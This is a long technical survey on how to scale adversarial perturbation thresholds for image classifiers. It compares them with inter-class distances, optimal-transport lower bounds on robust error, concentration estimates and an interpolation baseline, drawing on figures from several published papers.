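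Even the most flexible support vector machine for digits does not meet this standard, reaching 0.32 when the threshold is 0.36. For the photographs, the threshold is 0.195, and the best of the five classifiers reaches 0.06.

Whether a classifier's average minimal perturbation can exceed half the average inter-class distance depends on how the inputs are arranged. If two inputs are each other's nearest neighbours of another class, at a distance D, the prediction switches somewhere on the straight line between them. If it first switches at a distance t from one input, the minimal perturbations are at most t and D − t, so their average is at most D/2. But if a hundred inputs of one class surround a single input of another, a classifier can draw its boundary tightly around that single input, so that the minimal perturbations of the hundred are almost as large as their inter-class distances.

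An example that Fawzi and colleagues constructed for another purpose illustrates this sharing. The task is to tell vertical lines from horizontal ones in four images of two by two pixels, each containing one bright line. The vertical images are also slightly brighter overall, because 0.05 is added to each of their pixels and subtracted from each pixel of the horizontal images. Every vertical image is at a distance of 1.43 from every horizontal one, so κ is 1.43. The mean minimal perturbation of a classifier that labels all four correctly is therefore at most 0.71, half of κ.

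A linear and a quadratic classifier both make no errors on these images. The linear one relies on overall brightness and has a mean minimal perturbation of 0.10, or 7% of κ. The quadratic one compares the pixels on each diagonal and so responds to the direction of the line. Its mean minimal perturbation is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is 49.5% of κ and within 1% of the best possible value. Relative to κ, the mean minimal perturbations of the two classifiers differ by a factor of seven, even though their accuracy is the same.

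### Half the distance and the full distance

The same reasoning limits the threshold ε, the most that an input is allowed to change. If two inputs of different classes are a distance D apart, their midpoint is D/2 from each, so it is in both allowed regions once ε reaches D/2. A classifier can give the midpoint only one label, which is wrong for at least one of the inputs. When ε is less than D/2, the regions don't overlap, because a shared point would mean the inputs were less than D apart.

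Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a classifier can attain the limit for a whole data distribution. They call the distribution r-separated if inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart. Their classifier assigns each image to the closest class. An unperturbed input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a change of length less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier's answer does not change.

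This construction resembles the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, but it uses the distance to every input that a class could produce, which can't be known from a finite training sample. The theorem therefore shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, without giving a way to learn it.

Risse and colleagues place a limit at the full distance between inputs of different classes. They write that changes of 0.25 or more in the ℓ∞ norm can turn CIFAR-10 images of different classes into each other, and that any classifier must trade accuracy against robustness at or above this size. (Their table gives the smallest distance as 0.27.) A single pair of inputs is enough to test the claim. The table below shows the minimum number of robust errors any classifier can make on the pair, depending on whether it labels both unperturbed inputs correctly or mislabels one.

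| Threshold | Both labelled correctly | One labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| ε below D/2 | 0 | 1 |
| ε from D/2 to just below D | 1 | 1 |
| ε equal to D or more | 2 | 1 |

In the middle row, a classifier can label both inputs correctly and be robust on one of them by drawing its boundary tightly around the other. Mislabelling an input would not improve robustness. Once ε reaches D, a perturbation can turn either input into the other, so a classifier that labels both correctly is robust on neither. It can be robust on one only by mislabelling the other.

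Risse and colleagues are therefore right that the trade-off, in the strict sense, begins at the full distance. But perfect robust accuracy becomes impossible at half that distance. By their figures, the largest threshold that a classifier could fully withstand on CIFAR-10 is 0.135 (about 34/255), half of the full distance of 0.27.

### Customary thresholds on a common scale

Half the smallest distance between inputs of different classes is a natural unit for thresholds, since a classifier could in principle withstand any smaller perturbation of those inputs. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (ImageNet photographs grouped into nine classes). They compared every training image with every training image of another class, then did the same for the test images. The last column is calculated from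 their figures.

| Data set | Threshold they used | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Threshold as a share of half the training distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 29% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 66% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 6% |

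On this scale, thresholds of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10 are about equally demanding, although the first is more than three times the second in pixel units. A threshold of 0.031 is more than twice as demanding on SVHN as on CIFAR-10. The threshold of 0.3, also customary on MNIST, is 81% of the half-distance. On Restricted ImageNet, the distance is 36 times the threshold, far above the range of three to seven times that Yang and colleagues give in summarising their table.

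All these thresholds lie below the half-distance, so the spacing of the images does not explain why networks fail at these thresholds. Yang and colleagues tested this by training a network on the test images. On CIFAR-10, it classified 99.99% of the test images correctly under attack at 0.031. A network with the same architecture and type of loss, but trained without the test images, classified 41.75% correctly. The comparison shows that networks of this kind can represent a classifier that is robust on these images, at least against the attack used, and that the difficulty is learning it from other images.

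### Six data sets in three norms

The choice of norm can reverse the order of the data sets. Risse and colleagues measured inter-class distances on six data sets after scaling all values to the range from 0 to 1 and removing duplicates and corrupted inputs. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. The human activity set is the only one without images, and each input consists of 561 values derived from smartphone recordings of people's movements. Each table cell gives the smallest and the largest distance from any input to its nearest neighbour of another class.

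| Data set | Inputs compared | Values per input | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 784 | 0.88 to 1.00 | 3.03 to 10.18 | 19.16 to 132.38 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | 784 | 0.36 to 1.00 | 2.00 to 10.70 | 24.87 to 194.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 3,072 | 0.27 to 0.70 | 3.61 to 18.57 | 130.77 to 831.44 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98,139 | 12,288 | 0.27 to 0.71 | 5.24 to 47.49 | 369.29 to 4,184.37 |
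| Human activity | 2,947 | 561 | 0.26 to 0.87 | 1.26 to 4.29 | 12.95 to 73.19 |
| German traffic signs | 10,000 | 3,072 | 0.07 to 0.62 | 0.90 to 19.54 | 31.46 to 833.22 |

In the ℓ∞ norm, the smallest distance on MNIST is more than three times that on CIFAR-10. In the ℓ2 norm, CIFAR-10 has the larger distance, and Tiny ImageNet has the largest of all. Much of this reversal comes from the number of values per input, n. Dividing the smallest ℓ2 distances by √n gives 0.108 for MNIST, 0.071 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.065 for CIFAR-10, 0.053 for the activity data, 0.047 for Tiny ImageNet and 0.016 for the traffic signs. This order is almost the same as in the ℓ∞ norm.

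A relative size needs no correction for dimension as long as the perturbation and the distance are in the same norm. If the norms differ, the ratio can depend on dimension. For example, the ratio of an ℓ∞ perturbation to an ℓ2 distance would shrink as images get larger, even if the change per pixel and the spacing per pixel stayed the same.

Risse and colleagues found that the distributions of ℓ1 and ℓ2 distances have similar shapes across the data sets and differ mainly in extent, while the ℓ∞ distributions differ greatly in shape. On MNIST, nearly every pair of digits has some pixel that is ink in one image and background in the other, and that pixel alone puts the ℓ∞ distance near its maximum of 1.

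Risse and colleagues also examined networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and on traffic signs. The Fashion-MNIST networks were trained for a threshold of 0.1, which is 56% of half the smallest distance in the table for that data set. The traffic-sign networks were trained for 4/255, which is 45% of half the smallest distance for the traffic signs. A threshold of 8/255 would be 90%. A threshold of 0.3, which Risse and colleagues consider impossible for the traffic signs, is more than four times the full smallest distance.

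### Sample size and faulty labels

The smallest distance between inputs of different classes depends on how many inputs we compare. On MNIST, Risse and colleagues found 0.88 with 10,000 images, and Yang and colleagues found 0.737 with 60,000, which is 16% lower. On CIFAR-10, the distance drops by 21%, from 0.27 with 10,000 images to 0.212 with 50,000. These drops make every perturbation threshold larger relative to the distance. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 8/255 goes from 23% to 30% of half the distance.

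Such declines are expected because a larger sample gives every image more potential neighbours. Sixty thousand images form about 36 times as many pairs as ten thousand, and a single unusually close pair determines the minimum distance. A fair comparison between data sets would therefore use samples of equal size. In their table, however, Risse and colleagues compare 98,139 images from Tiny ImageNet with 2,947 inputs from the activity data, and Fawzi and colleagues calculate κ from 2,000 digits and 1,000 photographs.

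A faulty label can change the minimum even more. One of the 73,257 images in the SVHN training set appears twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, which makes the smallest distance zero. Another very close pair includes an image that Yang and colleagues describe as clearly mislabelled. After they removed three images, the smallest distance rose to 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, they found three photographs that appeared twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other noisy images.

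Removing such images is reasonable if the goal is to measure how far apart the true classes are. However, someone must judge which images are faulty, because a close pair may be a labelling error or a real case in which two classes look alike. That judgement can determine whether a threshold appears attainable.

### The smallest distance or the average

Averaging over all inputs makes the measure stable, since three bad images among 73,257 barely affect the mean. A mean such as κ also describes typical inputs instead of one extreme pair. But in the ℓ∞ norm, the mean depends very little on the classes. Yang and colleagues assigned random labels to the images and measured the distances again.

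| Data set | Smallest distance, original labels | Smallest distance, random labels | Mean distance, original labels | Mean distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.479 | 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.492 | 0.485 |

They concluded from the smallest distances that images of different classes lie farther apart than images of the same class. The smallest distances fall sharply when labels are assigned at random, since near-duplicates of the same class then often receive different labels. But the mean distance falls by less than 1% on CIFAR-10 and by less than 2% on SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. With ten random labels, an image's nearest neighbor has a different label nine times out of ten, so the mean under random labels is close to the average distance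 to the nearest image of any class. For these three data sets, the mean distance to another class therefore mostly reflects how densely the images fill the space.

This weakens the case for using a mean ℓ∞ distance to correct for class spacing, because the distance would hardly change if labels that follow the content of the images were replaced with meaningless ones. The labels matter more on MNIST, where the distance drops by 9%. Yang and colleagues ran the experiment only in ℓ∞, so it is unknown whether κ has the same weakness in the ℓ2 norm.

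*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.309 for the CIFAR-10 training images, which is between the smallest distance and the mean over individual images. The paper appears to take the smallest distance for each pair of classes and average over the pairs, since even the largest value in its table, 0.412, is below the mean over images. A threshold of 8/255 is 30% of half the smallest distance, 20% of half the average over pairs of classes, and 13% of half the mean over images.

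Sample size also affects the average over pairs of classes. Park and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.211 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.067 on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes. Yet the average over pairs of classes is higher on CIFAR-100, at 0.371. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class instead of 5,000, so each pair of classes has one hundredth as many pairs of images that could be a close match. This could explain the higher average even if the classes are no farther apart.

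The smallest distance is the one to compare with a threshold when judging whether perfect robustness is possible, because a single close pair rules it out. The mean is better for judging a typical perturbation, as long as the labels have a real effect on the mean. Risse and colleagues plot the whole distribution, which avoids choosing between the two and also shows how many inputs have close neighbours of another class.

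### Equal distances with unequal robustness

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, used variants of MNIST to test whether two versions of the same data with equal inter-class distances are equally hard to defend. They should be if inter-class distance captures everything about a data set that matters for robustness. One variant smooths the edges of the digits, and another rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. People can read the digits in all of them.

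They measure distance with a three-step average instead of the minimum or κ. For each image, they average the ℓ2 distances to the closest 10% of images from other classes. They then average the lowest 10% of these values within each class, and average the results over the classes. This figure is less sensitive to single odd images than the minimum, but still focuses on images near another class.

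To equalise the distances, they reduced the contrast of the original and rounded images by replacing each pixel value x with α(x − 0.5) + 0.5, where α is less than 1. They adversarially trained a network of the same design on each variant and attacked it with perturbations of size up to 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives the share of test images that each network still classified correctly.

| Distance | Smoothed digits | Original digits, reduced contrast | Rounded digits, reduced contrast |
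|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

At equal distance, the network for smoothed digits made six to seven times as many errors under attack as the one for rounded digits. Larger networks did not remove the gap. Robust accuracy on the most heavily smoothed of these three variants was 89.8% with twice as many channels in each layer and 88.4% with four times as many.

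One objection is that the distances are in the ℓ2 norm but the attack is in the ℓ∞ norm. Ding and colleagues say that ℓ∞ distances between images are nearly always close to 1 and so do not distinguish data sets. That is true of MNIST but not of nearest neighbours in general, since Yang and colleagues measured a mean of 0.479 on CIFAR-10.

Switching to ℓ∞ would only partly solve the problem. Any two rounded digits that differ are exactly 1 apart, or 0.82 after the contrast reduction in the first row. For the original digits with reduced contrast, the figures by Yang and colleagues imply a smallest distance of about 0.71 and a mean of about 0.96. The smallest distances would therefore correctly predict that the rounded digits are easier to defend, but the means would predict the opposite.

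The distribution of pixel values offers a more direct explanation. In the first row, every pixel of a rounded digit is either 0.09 or 0.91. A classifier that begins by rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 would undo any change smaller than 0.41, so perturbations of up to 0.3 could not affect its output. The original digits have a few grey pixels at their edges that perturbations can push across the midpoint, and smoothing creates many more. This protection depends on individual pixel values, which an average distance between images does not show.

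Ding and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between distance and robustness across their variants. On CIFAR-10 they pushed pixel values towards 0 and 1, which moves the images apart. At a moderate setting, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 78.1%, while the ordinary accuracy of networks trained without attacks fell only from 95.0% to 93.3%. The distance is a useful but incomplete indicator of robustness. The results also come from only one training method, and a better method might narrow the gaps between variants.

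### Distance within a class

Park and colleagues argue that an input's distance to other classes is not informative enough without its distance to its own class. A test image can be far from every training image of another class but even farther from those of its own class. A nearest-neighbour classifier then mislabels the image even without a perturbation.

R-alignment adds a condition on the spread of each class. A data set is R-aligned if any two inputs of the same class are at most 2R apart and inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, with r greater than R. Every training input of the right class is then closer to the input being classified than any input of another class is, so a one-nearest-neighbour classifier makes no errors.

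None of the five data sets meets the condition. In the ℓ∞ norm, the largest distance within a class is 1.0 on all of them, while the smallest distance between classes ranges from 0.067 on CIFAR-100 to 0.737 on MNIST. But the condition is far stricter than accuracy requires, because it compares the two most dissimilar members of a class with the two most similar members of different classes. Two images are 1.0 apart if even one pixel is black in one and white in the other.

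The performance of the one-nearest-neighbour classifier is more informative, because it depends on whether the closest training image belongs to the right class. Park and colleagues list 21.08% for MNIST, 81.77% for CIFAR-10 and 95.47% for CIFAR-100 as test accuracies. These must be error rates, since their text describes the error rate as considerably high, and comparing raw pixels could not classify 95% of CIFAR-100 correctly. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give an error rate of 90%, about eight percentage points higher than the classifier's. The ℓ∞ distance between photographs therefore carries little information about their classes, which fits the finding that random labels leave the mean distance almost unchanged.

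A perturbation must be at least half of a training input's inter-class distance to change the label that a one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives that input. Yet when this classifier measures distance in the ℓ∞ norm, it mislabels about four out of five new photographs from CIFAR-10. Reaching the reference mark of one half on the training inputs is therefore evidence of a good classifier only if the classifier is also accurate on new inputs.

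Park and colleagues disagree with Yang and colleagues and conclude that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy is intrinsic to the input space. Their evidence shows only that one particular classifier fails, whereas an intrinsic trade-off would have to hold for every classifier. Yang and colleagues trained a network with access to the test images, and it was both accurate and robust against their attack on the same CIFAR-10 photographs.

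Park and colleagues address the problem by training networks to bring inputs of the same class close together in the layer just before the final classification. Distances in that layer may reflect class membership much better than pixel distances do. But they differ from network to network, so they cannot replace κ as a common baseline for all classifiers on a data set.

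## The largest perturbation that any classifier could withstand

Some robust error becomes unavoidable once the threshold reaches half the smallest distance between inputs of different classes. Because a single close pair determines that point, it doesn't indicate how many errors the best classifier would make at larger thresholds. Several bounds address this by using the data alone to calculate a limit on the robustness of one kind of classifier or of all possible classifiers. They could therefore provide an upper reference point for perturbation size that doesn't depend on any trained model.

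### Limits for linear and quadratic classifiers

The limit for error-free linear classifiers, half the distance between the average images of two equally common classes, follows from the formula for their minimal perturbations, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. Without errors, the score w·x + b is positive for one class and negative for the other, so averaging over both classes cancels the constant b:

mean minimal perturbation = w·(m₁ − m₂) / (2‖w‖₂) ≤ ½‖m₁ − m₂‖₂

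Here m₁ and m₂ are the average images. The two sides are equal when w points from one average to the other. If the images within each class vary a lot, the averages can be close together even though the individual images are far apart.

The limit is higher for a classifier that makes errors. For inputs of length at most 1 and an error rate R, Fawzi and colleagues prove a limit of ½‖m₁ − m₂‖₂ + 4R.

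They also cover quadratic classifiers, which predict from the sign of xᵀAx for a symmetric matrix A with both positive and negative eigenvalues. The averages of the pixel values no longer matter. What counts is C₁ and C₂, the matrices of average products of two pixel values in each class. For equally common classes and inputs of length at most 1,

mean minimal perturbation ≤ 2√(½K‖C₁ − C₂‖\* + 2KR)

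where ‖·‖\* here stands for the sum of a matrix's singular values, and K ≥ 1 caps the ratio between the sizes of A's most positive and most negative eigenvalues. The square root appears because the score changes with the square of the distance. Moving an input by √(f/ν) along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −ν is enough to bring a positive score f down to zero or below.

The table compares the limits with the support vector machines from the previous section, using K = 1, as Fawzi and colleagues did. The limits that include errors are calculated from the support vector machines' training error rates.

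| Classifier and task | Limit without errors | Limit at the measured training error | Measured mean minimal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, digits | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Linear, photographs | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Quadratic, digits | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.19 |
| Quadratic, photographs | 0.87 | 1.05 | 0.03 |

The limits are close to the measured values only for linear classifiers with no training errors. With a training error of 14.5%, the limit for the linear photograph classifier is 16 times the measured value.

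The quadratic limits are too loose to be useful here. A quadratic score is zero for an all-black image, which Fawzi and colleagues count as a switch of the prediction. Darkening any of these images to black is therefore enough, and that is a change of length 1, less than the limit of 1.4 for the digits. The mean inter-class distance κ gives a smaller upper limit for any classifier without training errors, at 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. Fawzi and colleagues took the gap between 0.87 and 0.03 as a sign that better training could make quadratic classifiers more robust, but much of the gap may come from the looseness of the bound. In their example of vertical and horizontal lines, the formula gives a limit of 2.19, while no error-free classifier can exceed 0.71.

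### Matching inputs that conflict

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, place no restriction on the classifier. For two classes with k inputs each and a threshold ε, the calculation has three steps:

1. Measure the distance from every input of one class to every input of the other.
2. Join two inputs if they are at most 2ε apart. Their allowed regions then overlap, and a classifier can be robustly correct on only one of them.
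3. Find the largest number M of joined pairs in which no input appears twice.

Each of these M pairs costs at least one error, so the robust error of any classifier on these inputs is at least M/(2k).

The matching problem in the third step is a simple case of optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Moving an input onto a conflicting input of the other class costs 0, and any other move costs 1. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that the lowest average cost equals 1 − 2 × (lowest possible robust error). For a finite data set, this follows from Kőnig's theorem, which implies that some set of exactly M inputs includes at least one member of every conflicting pair. Some classifier is robust on every input outside that set, so the bound is exact.

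Suppose class A has inputs at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and class B has inputs at 3.6, 6 and 7. At ε = 1, inputs from different classes conflict if they are at most 2 apart, so only 2 and 3.6 conflict. The lowest possible robust error is therefore 1/6. A classifier that switches from A to B just above 3 achieves this error. It labels all six unperturbed inputs correctly, and only the input at 3.6 can be misclassified under attack. The transport cost gives the same result, since one of the three moves has cost 0 and the average cost is 2/3, which equals 1 − 2 × 1/6.

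| ε | Conflicting pairs | Pairs in the largest matching | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 1.8 | 3 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 1/2 |

At ε = 1.8, the input at 3.6 conflicts with all three inputs of class A, but the error stays at 1/6 because misclassifying that one input resolves every conflict. An outlier close to many inputs of another class therefore has little effect on the bound.

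### Where the bound leaves zero

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for classes 3 and 7 of three data sets, with 2,000 training images per class. In the ℓ∞ norm, the bound is almost always zero on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST until the threshold reaches 0.5, where the lowest robust error is 0.5. That error does not depend on the data, because an image with every pixel at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible image, which makes any two classes of images indistinguishable at that threshold.

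On CIFAR-10, with cats and horses as the two classes, the bound rises above zero after 0.2, or about 51/255. For all ten classes and 50,000 images, the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues measured implies that the bound rises above zero at 0.106, or 27/255. The choice of classes and the number of images thus change this threshold by a factor of about two. Both values are far above the usual 8/255.

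In the ℓ2 norm, the threshold at which the best classifier does no better than chance is much larger for CIFAR-10 than for the other two data sets. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10's classes are better separated. But much of the difference may come from CIFAR-10 images having more values, as it did with the inter-class distances, and in the ℓ∞ norm the best classifier's error rises above zero at a smaller threshold for CIFAR-10 than for the other two.

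Adversarial training failed to converge above a threshold of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. These thresholds do not follow the order of the ℓ2 limits, because CIFAR-10 has the lowest threshold but the largest limit.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, pairs of inputs are not enough, so *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) also records every larger set of inputs from different classes whose allowed regions all share a point. In the ℓ2 norm, such a point exists if the smallest ball containing the inputs has radius at most ε.

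They allow the classifier to choose its answer at random. If pᵥ is the share of the data that input v represents, and qᵥ is the probability that the classifier labels v correctly under the worst attack, the best classifier solves a linear programme:

maximise Σ pᵥqᵥ subject to qᵥ ≥ 0 and Σ qᵥ ≤ 1 over every conflicting set

The sum in the constraint can't exceed 1 because the probabilities of all the classes at a shared point add up to 1. The lowest robust error is 1 minus the maximum.

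Three equally common inputs of different classes, each at distance D from the other two, show why the larger sets matter. Each pair conflicts once ε reaches 0.5D, but all three regions share a point only from about 0.577D, the radius of the circle through the three inputs. Between these thresholds, a classifier can achieve a robust error of 1/2 by choosing at random between the two possible classes wherever two regions overlap. A classifier without randomness can protect only one of the three inputs, for an error of 2/3. From 0.577D upwards, no classifier can achieve an error below 2/3. Randomness never helps when there are only two classes.

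Larger conflicting sets made little difference on real images. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 threshold of 3, Dai and colleagues found 3 million sets of three and 10 million sets of four, and none of them changed the bound computed from pairs. At a threshold of 4, computing the bound took about 3 minutes with pairs and nearly 3 hours with sets of up to three, and did not finish within a day with sets of up to four. Leaving sets out can only lower the bound, so the result remains valid.

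For the digits 1, 4 and 7 of MNIST, they solved the full problem. The table gives the lowest possible robust error.

| ℓ2 threshold | Test set | 1,000 training images per class | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 | 0.0045 |
| 2.5 | 0.0149 | 0.0193 | 0.0260 |
| 3 | 0.0773 | 0.0877 | 0.1098 |
| 3.5 | 0.2181 | 0.2283 | 0.2587 |
| 4 | 0.3987 | 0.4083 | not computed |

Trained networks fell far short of these limits. On aeroplanes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, adversarial training could not get the robust error much below 0.6 at a threshold where the best possible error is near zero and random guessing would give 0.67. This was the error on the training images, so poor generalisation can't explain it. For all ten digits, the best network with a proven guarantee that Dai and colleagues found had an error of 0.44 at a threshold of 2. They give the optimum there as 0,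 but it must be slightly higher, because their own figure for three digits is 0.0045.

### A finite sample and the distribution behind it

These bounds are exact for the images in a sample, but a classifier also has to work on new images. On average, the bound for a sample can't exceed the lowest robust error for the distribution it was drawn from, because a classifier tailored to the sample does at least as well on it as the best classifier for the whole distribution. The bound in the MNIST table accordingly rises with the number of training images.

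However, the sample bound can fall far short. One example has two equally common classes that follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and a variance of 1 in every direction. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that the lowest robust error in the ℓ2 norm here is Q(‖μ‖₂ − ε) for ε up to ‖μ‖₂, where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. With ‖μ‖₂ = 2 and ε = 1, this is Q(1), or 16%.

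The paper does not compare this figure with the bound from a sample. In 3,072 dimensions, two inputs of different classes are typically about 78 apart and conflict only if they are at most 2 apart. A sample of any realistic size contains no conflicting pair, so the matching bound is zero, while the true limit is 16%. Real images are not spread out like this, but the example shows that a bound of zero is not evidence that a robust classifier exists for new images.

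Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, aim at the underlying distribution directly. Their argument concerns the error region E, the set of all inputs that a classifier gets wrong. An attack succeeds on every input within ε of this region, so the classifier's error under attack is the probability of the enlarged region E_ε. If ordinary error is at least α, the error under attack is at least

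h(α, ε) = smallest probability of E_ε among all regions E with probability at least α

If the inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the best place for the error region would be at one end, where it would grow from 0.05 to 0.15, rather than in the middle, where it would grow to 0.25. In some high-dimensional distributions, every region with a probability of 1% lies within a small distance of almost all inputs. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, and it makes any classifier with a 1% error rate vulnerable to small perturbations.

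This bound requires the classifier to make some ordinary errors and disappears when α = 0, whereas the matching bound can be positive even when the classifier makes none. The concentration function also does not depend on the classes, so any region of sufficient probability counts as an error region, however implausible it would be for a classifier to fail there. For this reason, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds constraints on label uncertainty to the search.

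Searching all regions is impossible, so Mahloujifar and colleagues restrict the search. For the ℓ∞ norm, they consider only error regions that consist of everything outside a set of boxes covering dense clusters of training images. They prove that the result converges to the true h if the numbers of boxes and images grow together at suitable rates. The table gives the test-set figures from *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, with α = 0.01 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10.

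| Data set | ℓ∞ threshold | Share of inputs in the error region | Share in the enlarged region |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.23% | 3.64% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% | 7.24% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.21% | 9.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72% | 8.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% | 28.83% |

Apart from sampling error, these figures are upper bounds on h, because a wider search might find a region that grows less, so they are not proven minimum errors for classifiers. The figure of 18.13% at 8/255 means that concentration alone does not force a classifier's error above roughly that level. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searches half-spaces instead.

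Mahloujifar and colleagues raised α to 0.127 to match the 12.70% ordinary error of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The enlarged region contained 29.21% of the test images, while the network's error under attack was 52.96%. They concluded that concentration does not explain the gap. The corresponding figures for MNIST, at a perturbation size of 0.3, were much closer: 8.28% and 10.70%.

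### The limit as a unit of size

One could use such a limit as a unit by dividing a perturbation's length by the threshold at which the lowest possible robust error reaches a fixed level, such as 10%. None of these papers proposes this, but it can be tested with the figures for the digits 1, 4 and 7. By linear interpolation, the lowest possible error reaches 10% at an ℓ2 threshold of 2.94 for the full training set and 3.04 for 1,000 images per class. A roughly sixfold increase in data lowers the unit by about 3%. By contrast, the smallest ℓ∞ distance on MNIST fell by 16% when the sample grew sixfold.

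The unit would also tolerate faulty labels. Removing one image changes the smallest possible number of robust errors by at most one, whereas a single mislabelled duplicate in SVHN reduced the smallest distance to zero. A better defence can't change the unit, because the calculation doesn't use a trained network. It would change the unit if the threshold came from a target attack success rate.

The bounds from concentration are less suitable because a unit based on them would depend on the chosen ordinary error rate, α. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the estimate rose from 18% to 29% when α rose from 0.05 to 0.127. The linear limit is easy to compute but applies only to linear classifiers.

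Even the matching bound may be far too loose on photographs, as the normal distributions illustrate. It also becomes harder to compute where the limit starts to rise. The mean inter-class distance may be a substitute that is easier to compute. Half of that distance, averaged over the classes that Dai and colleagues list, is 3.0 on MNIST and 4.8 on CIFAR-10. Their upper estimate of the lowest robust error starts to rise sharply at perturbation sizes of 3.0 and 4.5, respectively. Two data sets are too few to rely on, and part of that rise comes from the estimate becoming looser.

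A perturbation well below the limit may still be too large for any classifier that we know how to train. Dai and colleagues tried larger networks on the three CIFAR-10 classes, but these helped only at the smallest threshold they tested. They also removed the training images that even the best classifier would get wrong, but the error at a threshold of 3 rose from 0.57 to 0.64. Mahloujifar and colleagues likewise warn that finding the classifier behind their estimate might be infeasible.

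For the normal distributions, Bhagoji and colleagues derive the lowest robust error for a learner who does not know μ and has only n labelled examples, assuming that μ itself comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. In the case above, with 3,072 dimensions, ‖μ‖₂ close to 2 and ε = 1, this error is about 34% for 768 examples and 18% for 7,680, compared with 16% when μ is known.

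## Interpolating toward another class until the prediction changes

On photographs, trained networks fall far short of the limits set by the data alone. The interpolation baseline instead uses the trained classifier to set its scale. It gradually blends an input with one from another class and records how far the blend has moved when the prediction first changes.

For a classifier f, an input x and an input x′ of another class, let

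α = smallest t between 0 and 1 such that f((1 − t)x + tx′) ≠ f(x)

The blend has then moved a distance of α‖x′ − x‖ away from x, so

interpolation baseline = α‖x′ − x‖

relative size = ‖δ(x)‖ / (α‖x′ − x‖)

where δ(x) is the minimal perturbation of x in the same norm. Unlike the minimal perturbation, the baseline allows only changes in the direction of x′.

Suppose that the decision boundary is 0.5 away from x at its closest point, that x′ is 10 away, and that the prediction first changes at α = 0.4. The baseline is then 4 and the relative size is 0.5/4 = 0.125, so the minimal perturbation is an eighth as long as the change needed along the straight line. Dividing by the full distance between the two inputs would give 0.05. The two ratios always differ by the factor α:

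relative size × α = ‖δ(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) points out that the minimal perturbation does not depend on the true class, so researchers can estimate it on unlabelled data. They can also estimate the baseline without true labels if x′ is any input that the classifier assigns to a different class from x. If the classifier assigns x and x′ to the same class, the prediction may never change along the line between them, in which case the pair has no baseline.

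### Published forms of the measure

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to this definition. It measures how far apart the decision boundaries of different classifiers lie, in order to find out why a perturbation designed for one classifier often fools another. It defines the distance from x to the boundary along a direction d of length 1 as the smallest ε > 0 at which f(x + εd) differs from f(x). When d points from x toward the closest test input with a different label, this distance is the interpolation baseline. The paper also measures distances toward an adversarial example and toward a random input that the classifier assigns to another class.

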